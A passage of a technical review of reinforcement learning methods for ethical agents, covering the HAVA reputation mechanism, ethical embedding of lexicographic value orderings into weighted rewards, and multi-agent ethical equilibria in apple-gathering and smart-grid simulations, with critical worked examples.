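After a violation, the reputation drops to δ at once, then recovers, slowly at first, at a speed that depends on α. With α = 10, an agent with no reputation needs four good actions to recover fully (0.001, 0.012, about 0.1, then 1), and with α = 0.1 it needs 45. A positive task reward r becomes w′r, and a negative one becomes (2 − w′)r, so an agent with no reputation gains nothing from success and loses twice as much from failure.

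Varys and colleagues first tested HAVA on a grid of 49 cells, nine of which are lawn. The agent gets 100 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step, and a social norm tells it to keep off the grass. They compared the returns of three routes:

| α | Good actions needed to recover | Worst shortcut over the lawn | Milder shortcut | Route around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
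| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

With α = 10, the worst shortcut has the highest return, because the agent has recovered its reputation by the time it reaches the goal. With α = 5, the agent arrives with a reputation of 0.26 and gets only 26 of the 100 points. The route around the lawn has the same return for every α, so the designer can lower α until that route is the best, which happens at α = 1.2.

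Breaking a norm can therefore also be worth the loss of reputation, depending on when the agent does it. An agent loses little if it breaks a norm long before a large reward, but it can lose nearly all of the reward if it does so just before. Once its reputation is at zero, a second violation straight after the first only delays the recovery. HAVA does avoid the donation loop, since a reputation can't rise above 1, but for the same reason it doesn't reward an agent for doing more than the norms require.

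The second experiment uses SUMO, a traffic simulator. A car crosses a busy junction, choosing its speed about 220 times on the way, and gets a higher reward for driving faster. The mandatory rules are a speed limit of 50 km/h and the simulator's safety rules, including right of way. The social norms concern how sharply drivers accelerate and brake. A neural network learned them from simulated drivers, who take between 217 and 225 time steps to cross. The car loses its whole reputation if it deviates from these norms by more than 1 km/h.

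With α at 10 or 0.5, the car finished in about 200 steps, which was too fast. With α at 0.1, it took 225 steps on average, and its speed differed from the drivers' by a mean of 0.8 km/h. The difference between the car and the drivers was not statistically significant (p = 0.42).

Varys and colleagues then removed one source of norms at a time, which researchers call an ablation:

- With only the mandatory rules, the car finished in 150 steps. It broke no safety rule but accelerated very abruptly to avoid having to wait.
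- With only the learned norms, it finished in about 160 steps. It accelerated like the other drivers but crossed the junction without stopping, which endangered other vehicles.

The first ablation is good evidence that safety rules alone don't produce considerate driving. The second is harder to interpret because it removed both the rules and the mechanism that replaces forbidden actions. The drivers in the training data stop at the junction, so the car was probably breaking the learned norms too and accepting the loss of reputation. Slower recovery of reputation might have prevented this, but Varys and colleagues didn't try any α below 0.1. They also didn't test a car that loses reputation for breaking the mandatory rules but can still break them.

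The experiment is also not a hard test of ranking rules above social norms. The simulated drivers follow the same model of safe driving that supplies most of the mandatory rules, so the rules and social norms probably conflict mainly when drivers exceed the speed limit.

### Who supplies the moral knowledge

In the scheme with penalties and praise, the designer supplies both. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, calls this an environment-designer approach, because the designer arranges the rewards so that ethical behaviour is in the agent's interest. He also applies it to a conversational agent that conducts surveys and has to be respectful while collecting as much information as it can. Someone has to decide beforehand which ways of asking are respectful.

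The normative prior's moral knowledge comes from the creators of a comic strip. Al Nahian and colleagues acknowledge that the strip reflects Western society at the time of its creation, and they claim alignment only with the norms of a particular group. Their agents also depend on how 50 online workers described the actions, since a different wording can change the classifier's output.

In HAVA, experts write the safety rules and laws, and the behaviour of a population supplies the other norms, so the designer doesn't have to list every unwritten norm of the road, which is probably impossible. But Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object in general to learning values from behaviour, because it ensures alignment with people's habits, which may not be ethical. This happened in the second ablation, where some of the simulated drivers exceeded the speed limit and the car that had only the learned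 norms did the same. The mandatory rules prevent this in the full version of HAVA, but they can't filter out behaviour that is legal but inconsiderate. Varys and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their suggestion for future versions, to take into account how common each behaviour is, would help only if most drivers were considerate.

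## Making one reward respect an ordering of values

Ordinary Q-learning needs a single reward number at every step, so a designer can't give the agent a reward vector and a value ordering directly. The designer has to combine the vector's entries into a weighted sum that preserves the ordering, which is called ethical embedding. For one agent, this means finding positive weights such that every policy that is best under the weighted sum is also best under the lexicographic order.

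The condition has to hold for every policy with the highest weighted sum, because if two policies tie and only one is lexicographically best, the agent may learn the wrong one. The weights have to be positive because a value with a weight of zero would have no effect, not even as a tie-breaker.

### One moral value

With one moral value and one task, there are only two rewards to add. In *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar fix the weight of the task reward at 1 and look for the smallest sufficient weight on the ethical reward. The ethical reward is the sum of penalties and praise. As in the previous section, they assume that at least one policy is ethical, which they compare to the maxim "ought implies can".

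The proof rules out the unethical policies one by one. An unethical policy has a lower ethical return than an ethical one, so its combined return is also lower once the ethical weight is large enough. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Any weight above the largest one needed to rule out a single unethical policy therefore rules them all out. Policies that act at random don't change this, since none of them can do better than the best deterministic policy.

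This version of the Public Civility Game uses rewards of 10 and −10 instead of 1 and −1, so the ethical returns are ten times those in the previous section and the ethical weight must exceed 0.7 instead of 7. The civil policy earns 0.84 less task return than pushing the garbage away without hitting anyone, but 1.2 more ethical return, and 0.84 / 1.2 = 0.7. A weight above 0.55 is enough for the civil policy to beat pushing the garbage anywhere, even onto the other agent. A designer who checked only this worst behaviour might therefore choose 0.6 and get an agent that hurts nobody but leaves the garbage lying around.

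### Several values

In their 2023 paper on multiple values, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues extend the method to a whole ordering of values. They illustrate it in an environment with one state and four actions, where value 3 is the most important, followed by value 1 and then value 2.

| Action | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Sum with weights 10, 1, 100 | Sum with weights 3, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
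| a1 | 5 | 4 | −1 | −46 | 15 |
| a2 | 1 | −2 | 8 | 808 | 33 |
| a3 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 843 | 47 |
| a4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 253 | 26 |

Actions a2 and a3 tie on value 3, with 8 each. Value 1 breaks the tie because a3 has 4 and a2 has 1. The ordering therefore prescribes a3, though some other orderings prescribe a different action. Both sets of weights select a3. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prefer the smaller set because they assume that rewarding an agent costs the designer something.

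Much smaller weights on value 3 would also work. Since a3 is at least as good as a2 on every value, it beats a2 with any positive weights. It beats a4 if six times the weight of value 3 exceeds the weight of value 1, and it beats a1 if nine times the weight of value 3 exceeds the other two weights combined. The weights 4, 4 and 1 meet both conditions and give a3 a total of 36, against 35 for a1, 34 for a4 and 4 for a2. Value 3, the most important value, then has the smallest weight, so readers can't infer the value ordering from the weights. Equal weights also select a3, so the example illustrates the definitions well but isn't a hard case for the method.

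### How large the weights must be

Harder cases need a general bound. Take two objectives, a greater and a lesser one, and give the lesser a weight of 1. A policy that falls short on the greater objective can compete only through what it gains on the lesser. It loses if the weight w of the greater objective is larger than the ratio of that gain to that loss. To defeat all such policies at once, the designer needs

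w > the largest value of (gain on the lesser objective) / (loss on the greater objective)

where the comparison is with a policy that is best on the greater objective, and covers every starting state. Among the policies that remain, all tied on the greater objective, the weighted sum then favours the one that does best on the lesser.

The bound on w can be high. If some policy gains 5 on the lesser objective and loses only 0.01 on the greater, w must exceed 5 / 0.01 = 500. The weight has to be this large because a strict order rules out even that trade, but a single nearly harmless policy can therefore raise the weight for the whole environment.

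For three or more values, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues start with the least important. They choose weights for the lesser values, combine those values into a single objective, and then treat that objective and the next value up as a pair. As written, this step can fail. Suppose the ordering is again 3, 1, 2 and three actions have the rewards (10, 10, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 5, 1). The ordering prescribes the second action. Weights of 1 and 1 seem fine for values 1 and 2, because the first action is the best on those two values by both the ordering and the sum. But the third action then scores 6 plus the weight of value 3, and the second scores only 2 plus the same weight, so no weight on value 3 can make the second action win.

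The repair is to choose the lower weights by comparing only policies that are best on the greater value. In this example, those are the second and third actions, so the weight of value 1 must be more than five times that of value 2. With weights of 6, 1 and 59, the three actions score 70, 71 and 70. Suitable weights therefore exist for any finite environment, as the theorem claims.

As worded, the theorem guarantees that, for some positive weights, every lexicographically best policy is also best under the weighted sum. Ethical embedding requires the converse, that every policy that is best under the weighted sum is also lexicographically best. In the civility game, a weight of exactly 0.7 satisfies the theorem's statement, but the civil policy and pushing the garbage aside tie for the best total, 2.27, so an agent could learn either. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue for the converse in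 their proof and state it correctly in their second theorem, so the wording error doesn't affect the method.

### Where the guarantee ends

The bound exists because a finite list of ratios has a largest entry. Suppose instead that a car can drive at any speed x between 0 and 1, gaining x on achievement and losing x² on safety. If safety ranks first, the lexicographic order requires the car to stand still. Under the weighted sum x − wx², the best speed is 1/(2w), which is 0.001 for a weight of 500. A larger weight can bring the speed as close to zero as the designer likes, but no finite weight makes it zero. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses this kind of approximation by design, with a single function that approaches the lexicographic order in the limit.

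Even in a finite environment, the weights are only guaranteed to rank the right policy first. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that no single reward is equivalent to a lexicographic order over two rewards, unless one of the two is trivial or they are equivalent or opposite. This does not contradict the 2023 theorem, because equivalence here means giving the same ranking of all policies, including those that act at random.

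Suppose three policies have returns of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) on the greater and lesser objectives. Any weight above 1 on the greater objective correctly selects the first. But if an agent follows the first policy with a probability of one in a million and the third otherwise, the lexicographic order ranks this mixture above the second policy, while a weighted sum does so only if the weight exceeds a million. Smaller probabilities require larger weights, so no single weight gets every comparison right. This matters a good deal for an agent that stops at the second-best policy, though not for one that learns the best.

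Learning is never exact in practice, and the smallest sufficient weight leaves the least room for error. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used a weight of 0.71 in the civility game. At that weight the civil policy totals 2.294 and the runner-up 2.282, so an error of little more than 0.01 in the agent's estimates could reverse the choice. Their agent still learned the civil policy, but a weight of 1 would have widened the gap to 0.36. If larger incentives are easy to provide, as they are in a simulation, the designer has little reason to choose the minimum.

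Very large weights cause the opposite problem. When the greater objective counts 500 times as much as the lesser, small errors in estimating it can outweigh the lesser one, and the agent may break ties wrongly. The theorem establishes what is best for an agent under the combined reward, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular learning algorithm will find it, especially one that approximates returns with a neural network. Adding a second learner would make this more complicated.

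### Finding the weights

Even a small grid has far too many policies to compute the ratio for each one, so the designer narrows the search to the *convex hull*, the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. If three policies have returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the first two belong to the hull and the third doesn't. The third is Pareto-optimal, but when both weights are 1 it scores 8 and the others score 10. Shifting weight from one value to the other leaves its score at 8 and raises one of the others above 10.

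Since suitable weights exist for every ordering, every lexicographically best policy must lie in the convex hull. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues state this as a corollary and build a three-step algorithm on it:

1. Compute the part of the convex hull that belongs to positive weights.
2. Sort its policies lexicographically and take the first one, which is the prescribed policy.
3. Find weights that make the prescribed policy better than every other policy on the list.

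The first step uses Convex Hull Value Iteration, which computes the returns of all the policies in the hull together instead of solving the environment again for each set of weights. The third step is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with linear conditions. The weight of achievement stays at 1, so the agent's own reward doesn't change. The other weights must be positive, and the prescribed policy's total must exceed every rival's by at least a small margin. If the agent can start in several states, the conditions must hold in each.

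If the society changes its value ordering, only the second and third steps have to run again, because the hull doesn't depend on the ordering.

The algorithm needs a model of how the environment works, and by the end of the second step the designer already has the policy the agent is supposed to learn. In a simulation, the designer could copy that policy into the agent and skip the learning. Embedding makes more sense when the designer controls the incentives but not the agent, as a regulator or platform operator might. This fits the environment-designer approach of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues.

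A designer who controls the agent can also keep the rewards separate. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* presents algorithms that learn a lexicographically best policy without any weights. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows that, under its assumptions, there is a policy that is lexicographically best from every state and depends only on the current state, just as with a single reward.

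Direct methods can also handle tolerances, which embedding can't always do. With a tolerance of 6 on the first objective, the policies (10, 0) and (4, 4) both remain, and (4, 4) is chosen because it scores higher on the second. No weighted sum would select it from these three policies, because it lies outside the hull. Adding up the rewards also hides which part was moral. As *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* points out, an ordinary Markov decision process can't separate the moral dimension from the instrumental one.

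### The autonomous car

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small simulated street. A car has to reach its destination without running over either of two pedestrians or driving across bumpy patches. It can go up, left or right and move zero, one or two cells at a time. The pedestrians choose between crossings at random and sometimes pause.

The car gets 14 for achievement when it arrives and −1 for every other step. It gets −10 for safety when it hits a pedestrian and −10 for comfort when it drives over a bumpy patch. The value ordering is safety, then comfort, then achievement.

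The relevant part of the convex hull contains 14 policies. Only one scores zero, the best possible result, on both safety and comfort, and it has a return of 6 for achievement. The algorithm gave achievement a weight of 1 and the two moral values weights of 0.75 and 0.55. With the combined reward, a simple Q-learning agent learned the prescribed policy. A car rewarded only for its own task would get 10 for achievement but lose 20 and 7.5 on the moral values, so behaving well lowers its achievement return by 4.

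The paper's reward vector lists comfort before safety, which would make the 20 a loss of comfort, but the discussion of the results describes it as a loss of safety. The vector is probably right. Bumps don't move, so crossing two of them gives a loss of exactly 20. Pedestrians move at random, and a loss of 7.5 fits an average of 0.75 collisions with them.

On that reading, comfort has a weight of 0.75 and safety, the most important value, has the lowest weight. A bump then reduces the combined reward by 7.5 and a collision by only 5.5. This does no harm on a street where the car can avoid both. If roadworks forced the car to either cross a bumpy patch or hit a pedestrian, a car trained on that street with the same weights would hit the pedestrian. The designer would have to rerun the whole algorithm for the new street, because the weights are valid only for the environment that produced them.

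These weights are odd because the linear program minimises the prescribed policy's weighted total, which is 6 × 1 plus zero for comfort and zero for safety. The total is 6 whatever the other two weights are, so the program can return any weights that meet its conditions. If some risk of collision were unavoidable, the prescribed policy would have a negative return for safety. Every increase in the weight of safety would then lower the total, and the program would have no minimum. Minimising the sum of the weights would be a better aim in both cases.

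The street is too small to show what the method costs, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also used WalkRoom, a generator of artificial grids with as many dimensions as there are values. Every move along a dimension counts against the corresponding value, and the agent has to reach a goal while moving as little as possible along the dimensions that matter most. They tested grids with two to nine values and two to nine cells per dimension, running each of the 64 combinations ten times. With seven cells per dimension, computing the hull took these average times:

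| Values | States | Time for the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

The other two steps took a few thousandths of a second at most. Computation time grows exponentially, partly because each extra value multiplies the number of states by seven here. But the time grows faster than the number of states, increasing almost 25-fold from six values to seven. Half of the 64 combinations took ten seconds or less, and 13 took more than ten hours.

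Seven values may be enough for many applications. The number of states is likely to be the tighter limit, since it would pass a million if the grid recorded the positions of a few more pedestrians.

### Strict priority or trade-offs

This is worth doing only if a strict order is the right way to combine values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue that "the end doesn't justify the means", so achieving an agent's own goal may never rank first. Only one value has to rank above achievement, so the ordering safety, achievement, comfort is allowed. A car that followed it could shake its passengers to save time but couldn't endanger anyone.

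In the earlier work on a single value, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to buy an object and should never steal it. If a designer picks the weights by hand, whether the robot steals depends on the size of its task rewards. A strict order removes that dependence, which is a strong argument for using one when the moral requirement is definite and the agent can fully meet it, as a robot with money can.

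It is weaker for values that come in degrees. In their later paper on firefighting protocols, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that several values require a trade-off, because actions are rarely equally good for all of them. They consider it difficult to define the right way to combine values, and assume only that a protocol is better if it improves on another for every value. Letting people choose among the Pareto-optimal protocols leaves them with the hard moral judgement and no guidance on how to make it.

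Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) also start without fixed weights. Their method learns from varied demonstrations of social norms, keeps a probability distribution over possible weights, and tunes the agent interactively to people's preferences. They tested it on a delivery task and an emergency task in which norms conflict. The resulting weights express the trade-offs people want rather than enforcing an order the designer fixed in advance.

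The designer may also not know which moral view is correct. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each ethical theory a *credence*, the degree of belief that the theory is right. Weighting each theory's rewards by its credence and adding them up can fail because the theories may use different scales. A theory whose rewards are expressed in millionths of a unit would have numbers a million times as large and dominate the sum. For theories as different as utilitarianism, which judges acts by the well-being they produce, and deontology, which judges them by rules, there may be no common scale.

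They propose that theories vote, with influence in proportion to their credence and regardless of their scale. In one version, each theory has a budget of votes to spend over time. This can produce bad results, because a theory's whole budget may go to the action it ranks highest, and an action that is acceptable under every theory but ranked first by none can't win. In a second version, *variance voting*, the program calculates for each theory how much better or worse each action is than average, divides by the theory's typical spread, and multiplies by its credence. The action with the highest total wins. Variance voting selects a3 from the four actions above when the three values are treated as theories of equal credence, the same action as the strict order selects.

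Arrow's theorem, a result about voting that Ecoffet and Lehman discuss, also helps explain the appeal of a strict order. The theorem implies that if a deterministic voting system never chooses an action that ranks below another under every moral theory, and never changes its choice between two actions because a third becomes available, then one theory must dictate the outcome. A lexicographic order has both properties, with the top value as the dictator. A compromise between theories requires giving up one of the properties. That may be reasonable when people disagree about morality itself, but it is harder to justify when a society has settled its ordering and only wants its agents to follow it.

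A society might also want to order values differently in different situations. Standards for autonomous vehicles define operational design domains, the road types, weather and speeds for which a vehicle counts as safe. AIhub's *Designing value aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) argues that these boundaries are functional rather than ethical or social, and proposes adding value-aligned domains. Comfort could then rank above achievement on a scenic route and below it on the way to a hospital. Embedding could support this with separate weights for each domain, as long as the ordering within each domain is strict.

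Strict priority is harsher when policies rarely tie on the most important value. In the car's simulated street, policies can avoid every collision, so comfort and achievement still affect which one the car follows. On a real road, almost every route and speed carries a slightly different risk, so ties on safety would be rare and the car would make a long detour to reduce the risk of a collision by one in a billion. A tolerance on safety would prevent this, but someone would have to decide how much risk to tolerate, which means trading safety off against the other values.

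## Several agents learning at the same time

Ethical embedding is safe for a single learner because the environment stays the same while it learns. With several learners, each is part of the others' environment. If the quick agent in the orchard tries donating for a while, the slow agent may learn to wait at the box instead of gathering. If the quick agent then stops donating, waiting becomes a bad policy and the slow agent has to learn again. Each agent's best policy depends on the other's, so the designer aims for an equilibrium.

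### Ethical equilibria

Each agent still has an individual reward for its own task and an ethical reward made up of penalties and praise. The agents' policies form an *ethical equilibrium* if no agent could raise its ethical return by changing only its own policy. This definition does not take individual rewards into account.

In a *best-ethical equilibrium*, each agent gets the highest ethical return it can, given what the others do. If several policies achieve this, the agent follows the one with the highest individual return. This applies the lexicographic order from the previous section to every agent at once.

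Suppose both agents in the orchard donate every spare apple until the box is full, and then stand still for the rest of the season. If the box stays full, they are in an ethical equilibrium, because neither can earn any more praise. The equilibrium isn't best-ethical, since either agent could gather more apples for itself without behaving any less ethically.

### A guarantee for dominant behaviour

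Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved in 2023 that a large enough ethical weight can make a best-ethical equilibrium dominant, meaning that each agent's policy is best whatever the others do. The proof assumes that the policies are already dominant in the lexicographic sense. This means that, whatever the others do, each agent's policy earns the highest possible ethical return, and no equally ethical policy would earn that agent a higher individual return.

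The single-agent argument then also applies here, because no change in the other agents' behaviour during learning can affect which policy is best.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues find the weight by fixing the policies of all agents but one, which leaves a single-agent problem they can already solve. They repeat this for each agent and take the largest weight. In a small orchard with room for five apples in the box, the slow agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the quick one 1.6, so both got 2.6. With that weight, both agents survived in all 50 test simulations. Without ethical rewards, the slow agent starved in 60% of simulations.

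This procedure also relies on the assumption that an agent needs the strongest incentive when the others already behave ethically. This is plausible where a few helpers are enough. For example, if one rescuer can save a drowning child, a bystander is most tempted not to help when somebody else is about to jump in.

Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, call the assumptions of the 2023 method strict. Every agent has to observe the whole environment and must have a behaviour that is best whatever the other agents do. The learning algorithm must also reliably converge, as Q-learning does. They think these conditions hardly ever hold in large, realistic environments.

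Even the small orchard meets them only roughly. Its agents don't see each other's stocks. Whatever the other agent does, an agent does best to donate spare apples to the box and take none when well fed. But the best route between the trees depends on where the other agent goes, because the slow agent loses every apple that both reach for and so should go where the quick one isn't.

### A larger gathering game

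Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, give up the guarantee to handle a much larger version of the Ethical Gathering Game. Five agents gather apples for a season of 500 steps, and each needs 40 apples to survive. An efficient agent has an 85% chance of gathering an apple from the ground, and an inefficient one has 15%. The donation box holds 15 apples. The game has more than 10⁶⁴ states, far too many for a table of returns.

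The individual reward is +1 for each apple an agent collects, −1 for each step on which it has too few apples to survive, and −1 for each apple it donates. The ethical reward, which represents the value of beneficence, is +0.7 for donating an apple when the agent has more than it needs and −1 for taking one from the box when it already has enough.

The game has two versions, a poor society in which two of the five agents are efficient and a rich society in which four are.

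As with a single agent, the designer has to find a weight w for the ethical reward. A donation gives an agent a reward of −1 + 0.7w, which is positive only if w is greater than 1/0.7, or about 1.43. This is only a lower limit, because donating also takes a step that the agent could have spent gathering.

### Finding the weight by training

The *approximate embedding* begins by training agents to show what ethical behaviour looks like in the game. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues developed the MALPPO algorithm for this. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a neural network to choose actions by changing it in small steps. A lexicographic version of PPO, which can put the ethical return first, already existed for single agents.

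MALPPO extends the lexicographic version to several agents. During training, a second network, the critic, uses all the agents' observations to estimate returns. Each agent chooses its actions using only its own observations. The result is the *reference policy*, an approximation to a best-ethical equilibrium.

However, the embedding is meant for agents that other people train. These agents will receive only a single reward, so the designer still needs a weight.

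To test a weight, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues build the single-reward environment and train five agents in it with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO that also uses a shared critic. They add up the ethical returns of all five agents and compare the total with the reference policy's total. If the two totals differ by less than 4, the weight is high enough.

They then look for the lowest such weight by binary search. The search starts with the interval from 0 to 10 and tests the midpoint. If the midpoint is enough, the search continues in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half. It stops when the interval is no wider than 0.2, which takes six training runs. The intervals they report imply these steps:

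| Run | Poor society | Rich society |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 is enough | 5 is enough |
| 2 | 2.5 is enough | 2.5 is enough |
| 3 | 1.25 is too low | 1.25 is too low |
| 4 | 1.875 is too low | 1.875 is enough |
| 5 | 2.1875 is too low | 1.5625 is too low |
| 6 | 2.34375 is too low | 1.71875 is enough |

The search therefore returns 2.5 for the poor society and 1.71875 for the rich one. A donation then earns an agent a net reward of 0.75 in the poor society but only 0.20 in the rich one.

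Part of this difference may come from the test. The reference policy has a total ethical return of about 40 in the poor society and 29 in the rich one, but the tolerance is 4 in both. The test therefore allows agents to fall short by about 10% in the poor society and 14% in the rich one.

Binary search also assumes that if a weight is enough, every higher weight is enough too. That is reasonable in theory, but training is partly random and the search trains the agents only once for each weight. If the run at 1.875 in the rich society had gone badly by chance, the search would have tried only higher weights and never reached 1.71875.

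Mayoral-Macau and colleagues want a low weight partly to limit the rewards and partly because a high weight can distract agents from their own task. Their search supports the second reason, since weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' individual returns and hardly raised their ethical returns.

### Survival in the finished environments

In the last step, five new agents learn in the finished environment with independent PPO. Each has its own networks, including its own critic, and learns only from its own rewards and observations. This is a fair test of the embedding, since agents from different owners would probably not share a critic either.

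The table gives the percentage of seasons in which all five agents survived:

| Policies | Poor society | Rich society |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 100% | 99% |
| Independent learners with the chosen weight | 100% | 98% |
| Agents trained without ethical reward | 10% | 66% |

The efficient agents learned to donate their surplus, and agents took apples from the box only when they had too few to survive. The effect is large in the poor society, but in the rich society it is smaller than the description of the game suggests. All agents survived in two thirds of the rich society's seasons even without an ethical reward, although Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that inefficient agents can't survive there unless the efficient ones help.

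Survival rates also leave out how well each agent lives. These are the returns in the rich society, with the four efficient agents added together:

| Return | Reference policy | Independent learners |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical, four efficient agents | 28.22 | 29.25 |
| Ethical, inefficient agent | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Individual, four efficient agents | 75.10 | 78.50 |
| Individual, inefficient agent | −7.93 | −18.10 |

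The inefficient agent is much worse off among the independent learners. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues explain that the efficient agents learned to gather apples faster, which left fewer for the inefficient ones. Since the inefficient agent still survives in nearly every season, it probably takes longer to reach 40 apples and loses 1 for every step below that number.

The test for ethical weights doesn't detect this. The total ethical return is 29.05 for the reference policy and 29.25 for the independent learners, so by this measure the new policies are slightly more ethical. The difference of 0.2 is well within the test's tolerance of almost 4.

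Testing each agent separately would not help, because the inefficient agent's ethical return fell by only 0.83. The ethical reward counts donations, not how long anyone goes hungry. A designer who cares about hunger would also have to compare the individual returns, or record how many steps each agent spends below 40 apples.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues note that the independent learners achieve better individual returns than the reference policy. This is true of the efficient agents as a group, but across all five agents the individual return fell from about 67 to 60 in the rich society and from 29 to 24 in the poor one.

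### Which equilibrium the learners reach

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues call an environment ethical if at least one of its equilibria is a best-ethical equilibrium of the original game. The definition allows other equilibria, and agents may learn one of those instead.

Suppose a fallen branch traps a neighbour in the orchard, and it takes two agents to lift it. Each agent decides whether to walk to the branch, which costs 1. If both go, they free the neighbour and each gets praise of 1, multiplied by the ethical weight w. An agent that goes alone can't lift the branch and has walked for nothing. Leaving out discounting, an agent's total reward is:

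| | The other goes | The other stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | w − 1 | −1 |
| **Stay** | 0 | 0 |

If w is greater than 1, both agents going is an equilibrium, so the environment counts as ethical. But both staying is also an equilibrium, because an agent that goes alone loses 1 however large w is.

Both agents staying even meets the definition of a best-ethical equilibrium. If one agent stays, the other earns no praise for going, so staying is just as ethical and better for the agent individually. The neighbour remains trapped even though neither agent could do better, ethically or individually, by changing its policy alone.

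The 2023 theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires a policy that is best whatever the other agent does, and going doesn't meet that condition. The approximate embedding doesn't have this requirement. If the agents settled on staying during the search, the search would treat the weight as too low.

A higher weight can still help the agents find the good equilibrium. Going is worthwhile on average if the other agent goes with a probability of more than 1/w. This threshold is about 91% for w = 1.1 but 10% for w = 10, which agents that are still trying out actions at random will easily exceed. So the lowest sufficient weight, which the embedding looks for, is also the one that makes it hardest for agents to start cooperating.

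The gathering game provides some evidence that this problem doesn't always arise. Agents learned to behave ethically with both MAPPO and independent PPO, and independent PPO involves no coordination during training. But an agent in this game is praised for donating whether or not the others donate, as long as the box has room, so it doesn't depend on a partner as the agents at the branch do.

The averages come from 2,000 seasons played with the trained policies, so they measure how reliably these policies behave but not how often a new set of learners would learn them. All the algorithms in the experiment are variants of PPO, although the aim is an environment that works for agents with any learning algorithm.

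It is also unclear how close the learned policies are to an equilibrium. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that deep learning is better described as finding an *ε-equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating alone. Neither paper reports an estimate of ε, which could be obtained by freezing the policies of four agents, retraining the fifth and measuring how much its return improves.

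### The cost of the search

Each environment required seven training runs, one for the reference policy and six for the search. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report a total of 420 million steps per environment. Since each search run averaged about 70 million steps, this total seems to cover only the search. The 420 million steps are equivalent to 840,000 seasons of apple picking in a single game with one moral value.

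*Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* describes a cheaper search, which needed only three runs on a variant of the game with a survival threshold of 15 apples. The first run uses a weight of 10 to obtain a reference policy, and the second uses a weight of 0 to obtain a selfish one. For each agent, the designer then calculates the weight at which the two give the same total return:

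w = (selfish individual return − reference individual return) / (reference ethical return − selfish ethical return)

For one of the efficient agents, this is (−125.33 + 164.65) / (15.33 + 0.28), or about 2.5. No other agent needed a higher weight, so the designers rounded it up to 2.6 and trained the agents a third time. All five agents survived in every simulation, whereas at a weight of 0 they never all survived. In 1,000 simulations, no agent took apples it didn't need from the box. The inefficient agents also had slightly higher individual returns than under the reference policy, so embedding does not inevitably cause the loss found in the rich society.

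However, the formula can give too low a weight. It compares a society in which everyone is ethical with one in which nobody is, while an equilibrium depends on what an agent gains by deviating alone. In the background section's example, two agents can each give away a spare apple, losing 1 while the other gains 3. Each gets 2 if both give and 0 if both keep, so the formula gives a negative weight, which implies that no ethical reward is necessary. But an agent gains 1 by keeping its apple, whatever the other does, so if giving earns praise of 1, the weight must be greater than 1 for giving to be the better choice.

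The agents would still keep their apples, so the algorithm would raise the weight by a small fixed amount and train them again. With increments of 0.1, it would need eleven runs to get past 1. The shortcut therefore saves the most time where selfishness benefits the individual even if everyone is selfish. In a dilemma where everybody would gain from cooperating, it could take longer than binary search.

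Mayoral-Macau and colleagues want to try the approximate embedding in other environments, but say researchers first have to build more multi-agent games with ethical objectives. They consider adapting the Cleanup Game, in which agents occasionally have to stop collecting apples to repair the water supply.

### Adapting to new values in a smart grid

An embedded environment is also built for one definition of ethical behaviour. If the society changes its ethical rewards, the designer has to compute a new reference policy and search for a new weight. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) instead developed agents that keep learning when the rewards change, but these agents are not guaranteed to reach an ethical equilibrium.

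The agents are buildings in a simulated neighbourhood, where a smart grid lets them exchange electricity. A local hydroelectric plant supplies energy to all of them. Each building also has a battery, produces a little energy of its own, and can trade with the national grid, whose energy is more polluting. The smaller version has 26 buildings (20 households, five offices and a school) and the larger one has 100. At every step, a building observes 11 numbers, such as the time and the charge of its battery, and sets six others, such as how much energy to consume, buy or sell.

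These numbers vary continuously, so an ordinary Q-learning table would need infinitely many cells. The QSOM algorithm solves this with *self-organising maps*, which are grids of reference points that move towards the data they receive. One map has 144 points for situations and another has nine for actions. The agent treats every situation as the nearest point on the map, so a table with 144 × 9 = 1,296 cells is enough.

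The nine actions can change too. The agent adds a small random variation to each action it takes. If the outcome is better than the agent's estimate for the original action, the points on the action map move towards the varied action. A second algorithm, QDSOM, uses dynamic maps, which rearrange themselves when the data change suddenly but leave regions they already represent well unchanged.

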